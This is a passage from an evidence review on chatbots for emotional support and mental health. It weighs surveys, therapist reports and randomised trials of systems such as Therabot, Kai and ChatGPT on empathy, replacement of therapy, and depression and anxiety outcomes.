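It is harder to tell whether people miss the shared feeling or the effort. Messages written with a chatbot's help can help separate the two, because the sender can still feel sympathy but has done less of the work. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI had helped write a supposedly human reply felt less empathy from it. This favours the effort explanation, but participants formed the suspicion themselves, possibly because the reply already seemed hollow. Zhao looked for the same pattern and found no clear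 evidence of it. A better test would randomly assign people to be told that a friend had spent either a minute or an hour on the same message.

The effort account is also hard to reconcile with *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In its four studies, people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, and replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathic. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with one more point of perceived empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. Perhaps readers judged effort by how polished the text looked, without considering that ChatGPT produces a paragraph in seconds. If so, perceived effort makes AI replies more attractive, and the label can't be reducing it.

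*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers a different reason for caring about effort. Empathy from a person changes what the recipient expects of the relationship. A friend who writes at length after a funeral will probably answer the phone next month, while a message that took no effort is a much poorer guide to future support. But the supposed humans in these experiments were mostly anonymous strangers who offered no future relationship. If commitment were the whole explanation, labelling a reply as human should have made very little difference to how people judged it. People may apply a habit learned with friends to strangers, where it has no use, and a real friend's advantage over a chatbot could be much larger than a stranger's.

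### Choosing a listener and talking live

Outside a laboratory, people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot and can decide not to. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labelled. Across four studies, participants chose the human 57–62% of the time, but rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones. In the last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them. They chose a human 58.4% of the time, but rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale for empathy and for making them feel heard.

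Part of the AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. The AI led by about 0.8 points when undergraduate assistants wrote them. It led by about 0.2 points when crisis volunteers and selected amateurs did, though that study also used different situations. The ratings also came only from occasions when people had wanted an AI reply, which may have raised the AI's scores.

Shi and colleagues removed that advantage. In two experiments, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants chatted by text for five minutes, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human was another participant with the same instructions to be supportive. Among the 944 people in the final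 analysis, the AI got better ratings than the human only from those who had said they would rather talk to an AI.

Before the chats, participants overall expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental than an AI. Both expectations were closely linked to which partner they chose. People who wanted an AI therefore brought a more favourable view of it to the conversation, which may be why they rated it more highly. The experiment can't prove this, because the two groups were self-selected and could have differed in other ways. It also compared the AI with untrained strangers, so it doesn't show how a live conversation with a therapist would have gone.

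After a short conversation with the AI, people became more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a human. Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

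## Do chatbots replace therapists or add to them?

Most regular chatbot users who have ever had therapy say chatbots haven't changed how often they see a professional. But more than a quarter say they now go less often, as do about half of the heaviest users. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether chatbots caused the change.

### Who goes to therapy less, and who goes more

For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Michiko Ueda of Syracuse University and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. They used an online panel, so the sample probably overrepresented people who are comfortable with technology. But the invitation didn't mention AI, so enthusiasm for chatbots can't have drawn people to this survey.

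In a typical week, 35% used AI to discuss or deal with a mental health concern. Two-thirds of them did so on only one or two days a week, and nearly three-quarters spent half an hour or less a day on it.

The researchers classed 99 people (5.5%) as heavy users. These people used AI this way every day for any length of time, five or six days a week for at least 30 minutes a day, or three or four days a week for at least an hour a day. The researchers describe heavy users as regularly spending hours on these conversations, but their definition also includes someone who writes to ChatGPT for five minutes every evening. Of the 99 heavy users, 53 were daily users.

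Respondents turned to family and friends for support more often than to AI. When they could name up to three usual sources of support, 60% named family and 58% friends, compared with 19% for general AI tools and 6% for mental health chatbots. At most 454 people named either kind of AI, although 638 used it weekly, so many regular users don't consider it one of their main sources of support.

Of the 638 weekly users, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked them whether their visits had changed since they began using AI for the same purpose.

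| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had seen a professional | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Seeing one now | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Former clients | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Casual AI users | 428 | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 51% | 37% | 12% |

Among people in therapy at the time, 44 reported an increase and 27 a decrease, but among former clients, only 29 reported an increase and 118 a decrease. The gap between heavy and casual users is too large to be due to chance, even though this part of the survey included only 83 heavy users.

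Respondents also rated how they would feel about seeking help from each source, using nine pairs of adjectives such as "useless" and "useful" on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen half imagined having a general mental health concern, and the rest imagined having suicidal thoughts. Professionals scored 1.7 points higher than AI for general concerns and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts. Both gaps were very large, at 1.20 and 1.36 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

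Heavy users who considered a general concern were the exception, rating AI 5.6 and professionals 5.3. This group had only 56 people, too few to rule out a modest preference either way. Heavy users who considered suicidal thoughts still rated professionals higher.

AI users rated professionals about as highly as non-users did, but had a better opinion of AI. This fits poorly with the "push-pull" pattern that Park and colleagues proposed for people's intentions, in which doubts about one source push people towards the other. If disappointment with therapists were a major reason for using AI, users should have rated therapists lower than non-users did.

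About 18% of respondents had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year. They were no more likely than others to use AI weekly, but their odds of being heavy users were 2.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9), after adjustment for depression and anxiety symptoms and personal characteristics. The survey can't show whether suicidal thoughts led to heavy use or the other way round.

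### Why fewer visits don't prove replacement

Ueda and colleagues caution that respondents were describing perceived changes from memory. Someone who started using ChatGPT two years ago may not remember how often she saw her therapist before that. The question also invited respondents to link two things that may have been unrelated.

The contrast between current and former clients comes partly from how the groups are defined. Therapy normally ends, so some former clients would report seeing a therapist less whatever they used. For example, a man who starts using ChatGPT in January and successfully completes therapy in June is, by October, a former client who sees his therapist less than before, even if the chatbot had no influence on him. Someone who began therapy in June and is still in it would be a current client who sees a professional more.

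Other former clients had finished therapy long before they tried a chatbot. They had no visits to give up, so they could truthfully answer "about the same". Including them lowers the percentage who reported a decrease, which could be higher than 28% among people who were in therapy when they started using AI.

The sample included 756 people who had seen a professional at some point but didn't use AI weekly for their mental health. They could have served as a comparison group, but the researchers didn't ask them whether their visits had changed. If 25% of them had also cut back over the same period, the 28% among AI users would be unremarkable.

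Distress could also influence both chatbot use and therapy, since people who recover may need less of either, but it doesn't readily explain the decreases in this survey. Among users with moderate to severe symptoms, 26% reported fewer visits, compared with 30% of those with milder or no symptoms. The shares were also similar for people with and without suicidal thoughts (30% and 28%). However, these measures describe people's recent condition, which may differ from how they felt when they cut back.

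A lost job, a change of insurance or a therapist's retirement could also reduce therapy visits and make a chatbot more attractive. The person may then be replacing therapy with a chatbot, but the chatbot didn't cause the drop in visits.

The survey also couldn't detect people who would have started therapy if they hadn't had a chatbot. The 127 weekly users who had never seen a professional weren't asked about changes in their visits. Some of them would never have sought therapy anyway, but others may have used ChatGPT instead of making a first appointment. This kind of substitution is particularly hard to measure because visits that never happen aren't recorded.

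### People who use both

People who are or have been in therapy are more likely than others to use chatbots for their mental health. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 43% of people in therapy did so weekly, compared with 39% of former clients and 24% of those who had never had therapy. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for symptoms. Income and education made no clear difference to use. If most people used chatbots because they couldn't afford a therapist, we would expect more use among poorer people and those who had never had therapy.

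A smaller study of people with more serious problems, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recently had a diagnosed condition, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or emergency care. Of these, 49% were in therapy, and 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. Only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. Being in treatment was one way to qualify for the study, which raised the share receiving care.

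Participants could give several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person. The most common was not wanting to burden or worry someone else (62%). Fewer said professional help was unaffordable (31%) or not available soon enough (29%). When asked for their most important reason, 49% gave one involving other people, such as fear of burdening them or being judged, and 19% gave one involving cost or access.

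Someone who doesn't want to worry her sister may talk to a chatbot instead, while still seeing her therapist. The chatbot then adds to therapy but replaces informal support. A study that only counts therapy appointments could easily miss this.

Some participants did avoid professionals. More than a quarter (28%) thought their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One woman cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would watch him if she were admitted to hospital. She may have felt safer being honest with a chatbot because it can't admit anyone to hospital, but it couldn't arrange care for her husband.

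Many clients don't tell their therapist that they use a chatbot. In Bernaerts and colleagues' Belgian survey of chatbot users, 42% of the public sample were in treatment and 40% had been in the past. Of those in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist about their conversations with AI. The figure was 88% among former clients, but some of them may have started using a chatbot only after their therapy ended, since most of the sample had used one for their mental health for six months or less.

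A chatbot could complement therapy less well if clients don't tell their therapists they use it. For example, if a therapist is helping a client with anxiety to stop asking for reassurance, the therapist would want to know if the client asks ChatGPT for it every night. However, *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, describes the effects of not telling a clinician as a "working hypothesis". Researchers have documented that clients don't tell their clinicians, but not whether this makes treatment less effective.

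### Do chatbots lead people to therapists?

Chatbots often advise distressed users to see a professional. In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of participants, and almost all of them thought chatbots should make such suggestions. Yet people who received these suggestions more often weren't clearly more likely to contact a professional afterwards. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), so the data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Half of the participants were already in therapy and may have had no reason to look for a professional.

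People whose chatbots more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). These suggestions were also more strongly linked with contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were. But the suggestions may not have caused people to contact someone they trusted. A user who has a close friend is more likely to mention that friend to the chatbot, which could prompt the suggestion, and more likely to call the friend anyway.

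How a chatbot behaves may also affect whether it replaces people. In the same study, the more often a participant's chatbot acted like a human therapist, the more likely the participant was to use AI in place of human support (a correlation of 0.30). Encouragement to keep talking to the AI was more weakly linked to replacing human support (0.19). The researchers can't tell which came first, since someone looking for a replacement might ask the chatbot to act as a therapist.

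A few users describe chatbots as a step towards therapy. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small randomised pilot, tested AI systems that taught mindfulness, one of the skills in dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. Participants found it easy to express difficult feelings to the systems but didn't regard them as substitutes for professional help. One participant became more willing to seek such help after using the system, which had made them aware of possible problems with their emotions. This shows that a chatbot can encourage someone to seek help, but not how often that happens.

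Young people often have no therapist for a chatbot to replace. About four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. RAND found that about as many young Americans asked AI for advice when distressed as received counselling, but those figures don't show how many did both, or how many would have seen a counsellor if chatbots didn't exist.

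Following people over time would help to separate these possibilities, but very little research of this kind measures whether they seek care. In the 28-day study with OpenAI described earlier, people's preferences shifted from humans towards AI when the conversations were personal, but this may never lead anyone to cancel an appointment. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of Clare, a mental health chatbot, for four and eight weeks, but focused on whether people kept using it and how they fared.

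*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends studies that repeatedly measure young people's chatbot use, suicidal thoughts, symptoms and use of treatment. The measurements should be frequent because a person's risk can change within days. Replacement would be more plausible if therapy visits fell after chatbot use rose. If visits fell first, chatbot use would look more like a response to losing care.

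Even this design couldn't rule out every other cause. A stronger study would recruit people from a therapy waiting list, encourage a random half to use a chatbot, and count how many in each half came to their first appointment. People who felt better might skip the appointment, so the researchers would also need to measure symptoms.

### What therapists see

In a survey of 300 therapists by It's Complicated, a European therapy platform, 72% said at least one client had talked in a session about using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier (Balick, 2026, *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*).

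American psychologists report similar experiences. In an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 psychologists, 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The association's release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, reports that 39% had spoken with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional, and 33% had patients who used it to help with their treatment.

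These are shares of psychologists, not patients, and the two can differ greatly. If only 3% of patients used AI as an extra therapist and each psychologist saw 14 patients, about 35% of psychologists would have at least one such patient. The survey also had a completion rate of 6.3%, and psychologists with something to say about chatbots may have been more likely to respond.

Surveys of therapists are also likely to make chatbots seem to add to therapy rather than replace it, because therapists don't hear from clients who have quit for ChatGPT or from people who never book an appointment.

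In *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (Kuang, Pope and Zhang, 2026), therapists generally found it helpful when clients used chatbots for therapy homework, to practise conversations or to organise their thoughts, and did not see this as a threat to their role. One client asked ChatGPT for advice after an argument with his roommate, and it suggested that he apologise. However, these clients were already in therapy, so a therapist could discuss the advice with them and correct it.

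Many therapists accept chatbots for some tasks but not for therapy itself. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 interviews with 23 Australian clinicians, who also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The clinicians strongly agreed that chatbots would help by reminding clients about homework (3.87) and that round-the-clock availability would benefit clients (3.70). But they rated the idea of chatbots offering intensive therapy between sessions only 2.13. They also tended to agree that clients might rely on chatbots too much (3.00).

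Clinicians may revise these views once they have seen a chatbot in use. Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots*, report on the same 23 people, only one of whom had experience of using an AI chatbot for mental health support. An 11-minute demonstration raised their average likelihood of recommending one to a client from 2.09 to 2.64 out of 4. Afterwards, 12 of the 22 who gave a rating said they were likely to recommend one. The demonstration used a fictional client and a chatbot that the researchers had built for the study, so it showed what a chatbot could do under favourable conditions. The study had no comparison group, and some clinicians may have given a higher rating because they sensed that the researchers expected one.

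Larger groups of professionals hold similar views. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that American counsellors see AI as a possible supplement to therapy but not a replacement, based on a survey of more than 770 of them. Clinicians in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* mostly agreed, though some thought AI could partly replace them in structured work, such as teaching coping skills. Of the psychiatrists surveyed by the American Psychiatric Association (2026), 86% supported evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps, and 77% thought the US Food and Drug Administration should have to clear such apps.

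In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries, many of whom insisted that AI could never replace a human relationship. The researchers call this a professional assumption, not an established fact. Therapists have a professional interest in believing it, but the researchers say their data can't show whether the belief reflects self-interest or concern for patients. They also criticise the commenters for rarely asking what a patient would have instead of a chatbot. Someone with no access to therapy may otherwise have no support at all.

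Still, therapists see some things that users may not report. Several commenters blamed AI for clients' delays in seeking help, and one thought it had contributed to a client's hospitalization. These accounts deserve follow-up, but a clinician can't know whether a client would have come sooner without a chatbot. The comments were also optional, so they don't show how common such cases are.

### Guidance for therapists and their clients

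The American Psychological Association advises therapists to ask patients about their chatbot use without waiting for them to mention it. In its 2025 health advisory, it recommends that therapist and patient agree on uses that fit the treatment plan and regularly review any advice the chatbot has given. For example, a patient with social anxiety might use a chatbot to rehearse introducing himself, but the therapist should remind him that he eventually has to practise with people. The association also urges patients to tell their therapists which tools they use, so the therapists can spot advice that conflicts with the treatment.

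Some experts would bring clients' chatbot conversations into therapy. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), one of them suggests that therapists encourage clients to share these conversations in increasing detail. A transcript could show a therapist late-night worries that the client may forget by the next session or be embarrassed to raise. But clients who use a chatbot because they fear being judged may write less honestly if they expect a therapist to read the conversation.

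In a 2026 guide for chatbot users, the American Psychological Association advises people to check mental health information with a health professional, ask for strategies based on established therapies, and limit their use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, work or other people. It also suggests asking the chatbot to challenge their thinking, which may partly counter the chatbot's tendency to agree with them.

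The American Psychological Association's advice to use chatbots only alongside a therapist is based more on professional judgement than on trials. The association acknowledges that research on general-purpose chatbots for mental health doesn't yet allow strong conclusions, and it calls for studies of how chatbots affect people's willingness to seek care. The advice also offers little to people who don't have a therapist. Psychologists are divided on whether chatbots will be able to help patients when no professional is available; in the association's survey, 40% were optimistic that they will.

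## Do chatbots relieve depression and anxiety?

In trials, chatbots have relieved depression slightly over a few weeks and relieved anxiety less, if at all. Nearly all of this evidence comes from therapy chatbots, which few people use. The best direct test of ChatGPT was small, short and inconclusive.

In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 80% of the public sample and 53% of the students called their conversations with chatbots rather or very helpful. The researchers caution that these ratings don't show that chatbots improve mental health. As with therapy, users may credit a chatbot with relief that would have come anyway. The comfort may also be real but last no more than a day.

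Trials are designed to measure more lasting changes. Most use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 that covers how often people have had nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. The GAD-7 is a similar questionnaire for anxiety, scored from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, and researchers often treat 10 on either as the threshold for a clinical problem.

### From Woebot to Therabot

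The first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot tested the original, scripted Woebot. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 students either two weeks with Woebot or an e-book. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that depression fell by 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group than in the e-book group, but that anxiety did not fall more.

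A later trial found that four weeks of Woebot was "noninferior" to a clinician-led group, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. But *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* notes that the trial reported no significance tests. Woebot's maker also tested a generative version (Campellone, 2025) but closed the app in mid-2025, so these trials are now mainly of historical interest.

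*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, NEJM AI, March 2025) reports the first trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 people Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

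Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Users improved more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. The percentages include any recovery that would have happened without the chatbot, because they measure users' total change rather than the difference between the two groups.

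Users spent about six hours with Therabot, about the length of eight therapy sessions. They rated their alliance with it at 3.59 on a standard questionnaire, similar to what patients report for human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. But the trial had no therapist group, so his comparison relies on other studies with different patients and control groups.

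The researchers also supervised Therabot's conversations. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice. About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. At the same rate, a million users would need some 130,000 corrections.

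### Why a waiting list can make a treatment look better

People on a waiting list know help is coming, so they may put off seeing a doctor or doing other things that could make them feel better. Some are disappointed not to have started. They also don't get the attention that the treated group gets, or the same expectation of improving. Everyone in a waiting-list trial knows which group they are in and rates their own symptoms, so hope and disappointment can both affect the scores.

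Suppose the average PHQ-9 score of chatbot users in a trial falls from 15 to 10. The average for similar people outside the trial would have fallen to 12, because some would have recovered or found help. The waiting-list average falls only to 14, because people on the list put off looking for help. In a fourth group, given a self-help workbook, the average falls to 11. The chatbot's advantage is then 4 points over the waiting list, 2 over people outside the trial and 1 over the workbook. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, these are effect sizes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the same chatbot could have a large or small effect depending on the comparison.

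It is hard to tell how much of this has happened in a real trial. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a therapy chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. These are the students' average anxiety scores on the GAD-7.

| Group | Before | After 12 weeks | Change |
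|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Kai's advantage over the waiting list was 2.07 points, but more than half of that came from students on the waiting list becoming more anxious. If waiting caused that increase, Kai's real effect was closer to 0.9 points. If anxiety was rising among students in general, Kai protected its users from the rise, and 2.07 points is a fair estimate. The second explanation is plausible because the trial took place in Israel in 2025, during a war, and anxiety rose just as much among students in group therapy, who weren't waiting for treatment.

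### Chatbots compared with other help

Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety, by 2.10 points. But group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so this result doesn't show how Kai would compare with a therapy that worked. On depression, Kai and group therapy both beat the waiting list, and the difference between them (0.65 points) did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Three months later, Kai's users were still less anxious than the other two groups, though only 64% of the students answered the final questionnaire.

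The same team reported almost identical results for 995 students in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. The average age matched to one decimal place, and the differences in anxiety matched to within a tenth of a point. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, describes two experiments, so the papers could cover different students, but their samples more likely overlap heavily. The second paper therefore can't be counted as independent confirmation.

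Human therapists did better than a chatbot in a trial with more severely affected people. *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with traditional psychotherapy among 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones. Among the women who saw therapists, anxiety fell by 45% on one scale and 50% on another, much more than in the chatbot group, according to Briefly's *AI vs. Therapist*.

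A chatbot may come closer to matching a therapist when the treatment is already written. In Sweden, people with social anxiety took an internet course of cognitive behavioural therapy and received feedback from either a therapist or an AI. They expected more from the therapist, but those who got AI feedback improved almost as much, according to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026). Their lower expectations of the AI fit the earlier finding that people judge the same words less favourably when they think a machine wrote them. The similar improvement suggests that much of the benefit came from the course itself.

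The makers of Limbic Care, a generative therapy app, tested whether conversation adds anything to written exercises. Their study, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht et al., 2026), recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores who weren't in therapy. For six weeks, some used the app and others used a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but depression and anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups.

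This result is more credible because the company had good reason to hope for a better one. People who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger fall in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated. The trial also can't show that either product worked, because it had no untreated group.

### Testing ChatGPT itself

Most people who seek support from a chatbot use a general-purpose one, so the trial most relevant to them is *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026). It compared ChatGPT, a generative therapy chatbot called ChatMind and no treatment over three weeks in 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Participants in the ChatGPT group talked with the chatbot three times a week, for at least ten minutes each time, about whatever was bothering them.

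| Outcome | ChatGPT against no treatment | ChatMind against no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| Depression severity and impairment | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) |
| Well-being | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) |

The figures are improvements in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. ChatGPT's only clear benefit was on the PHQ-9 depression scale, where its users improved by 2.5 points more than people who got no treatment. That is less than the 3.3 points or so that researchers often take as the smallest change that matters to a patient. ChatGPT had no clear effect on the second depression scale, which also measures how much depression interferes with daily life.

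Even the PHQ-9 result is fragile. Kuta and colleagues had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment as a formal test, and they did not correct for testing four outcomes. A simple correction would raise the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Many participants also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 60% of the ChatGPT group, 64% of the ChatMind group and 65% of the untreated group completed the final questionnaire, but in one of its tables these shares are 53%, 34% and 56%. People who liked AI were more likely to stay. If people who did not benefit from the conversations were more likely to leave, the results would overstate the benefit.

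The trial found no clear difference between ChatGPT and ChatMind, but it was too small to show that they work equally well. On the PHQ-9, the data are compatible with a moderate advantage for either one. The researchers recruited some of the participants through a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company. Any resulting bias would more likely have favoured ChatMind.

### Why Therabot's results don't apply to ChatGPT at night

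Therabot's users often wrote to it in the middle of the night, as people do with ChatGPT. But the researchers had trained Therabot on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. When the app detected suicidal thoughts, it offered a button to call a crisis line, and staff could contact a user if a conversation went badly. Kai also had safeguards. Software flagged signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them.

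The trial tested Therabot together with its prompts, safeguards and staff, so it can't show how much benefit would remain without them. People who use ChatGPT on their own have no research team involved. They also decide what to discuss and when to stop, so they may never try the exercises that a therapy program would have set. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

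Therabot's participants also differed from typical chatbot users. They had been screened for a particular condition and had signed up for a treatment study. Many people who confide in ChatGPT are upset about a bad week at work or conflict with their mother, and have little depression to relieve. Others may be too ill to qualify for most trials.

The evidence applies even less to companion chatbots. Heinz and colleagues wrote that developers had not trained them to treat clinical symptoms or evaluated them for that purpose, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports.

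ChatGPT may still help. Kuta and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a lighter version of it in the winter of 2024–25, and current models are far more capable. They may give better advice, or they may only be more pleasant to talk to. In the Limbic trial, more pleasant conversations kept people using the app for longer but didn't make them any better.

### Combining the trials

A meta-analysis combines trials into one average effect, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Three meta-analyses from 2026 cover somewhat different chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy. The third, from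 the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covers generative chatbots, and *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises it. The table gives symptom reductions in standard deviations.

| Source | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
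| Yesil, on generative chatbots | 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

The reviews by Gong and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues may differ on depression partly because of whom the trials recruited. Gong and colleagues required participants to have at least mild symptoms at the start, so they left out two trials that people could join without symptoms, one of new mothers in the United States and one of young adults in Malawi. Yuan and colleagues included both trials, which supplied nearly half of their 1,301 participants. People with few symptoms have little room to improve. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports another disappointing result among women around the time of childbirth.

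The figure for generative chatbots is the most relevant to current technology, and also the lowest. In Kai's trial, PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 5.2, so an effect of 0.21 would be roughly one point out of 27. A few people could still benefit a lot even if the average effect is small. But when the researchers used a more cautious method, which allows for uncertainty about how much trials differ, the interval widened to include zero (−0.04 to 0.46).

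*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials in young people, found that chatbots that choose from stored replies had the most reliable effect on depression. The estimated effect of generative chatbots was potentially large but too uncertain to be statistically significant. This doesn't establish that older, scripted chatbots work better. Only two of the ten chatbots in the analysis by Yuan and colleagues were generative, and the trials of old and new chatbots differed in their patients, length and comparison groups.

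Results also vary widely around the average. Gong and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. For depression, it ran from a very large benefit (1.23) to a slight harm (−0.13). A single trial can greatly change estimates of how much results differ. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials with 2,220 participants, and removing the 2017 Woebot trial of 70 students lowered the share of variation due to real differences between trials from 87% to 60%.

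The measured benefit of chatbots seems to depend on what they are compared with, but the evidence is mixed. Among university students, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an effect of about 0.4 against weak comparisons and no reliable effect against another conversational program (*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*). Gong and colleagues did not find smaller effects in trials with "active" control groups. But they counted usual care and limited attention as "active", along with real alternative treatments, so some of those groups may have received little more help than people on a waiting list.

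The benefits may fade after treatment ends. In the analysis by Gong and colleagues, the effect on depression fell from 0.55 at the end of treatment to 0.32 at follow-up, when the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. Few of the 20 generative trials followed anyone for more than three months. The quality of these trials is also poor, with reviewers judging 14 to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

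### Depression among people who use chatbots

Surveys can give the opposite impression, because people who confide in chatbots tend to be more depressed than those who don't. Bernaerts and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,800 American adults by Stade and colleagues, in which 24% had used a language model for mental health support. These users were more likely than others to report a diagnosis such as major depression or an anxiety disorder. Israeli adults in severe distress and Americans with suicidal thoughts, described earlier, were also more likely to turn to AI or use it heavily.

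As with loneliness, such surveys can't show whether depression or chatbot use came first. Depression may lead people to chatbots, long conversations may worsen it by replacing sleep or exercise, or something else may cause both.

Even a chatbot that helps everyone who uses it can look harmful in such a survey. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are depressed and score 15 on the PHQ-9, while the other 800 score 3. If half of the depressed people and a tenth of the others use a chatbot for support, and it lowers every user's score by one point, the 180 users will average 8.7 and the 820 non-users 4.5. It would be accurate to report that users are far more depressed on average, even though each of them would have scored a point higher without the chatbot.

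Even studies that follow people over time could mislead, because someone may sense a depression coming on and start talking to a chatbot before their questionnaire answers show it.

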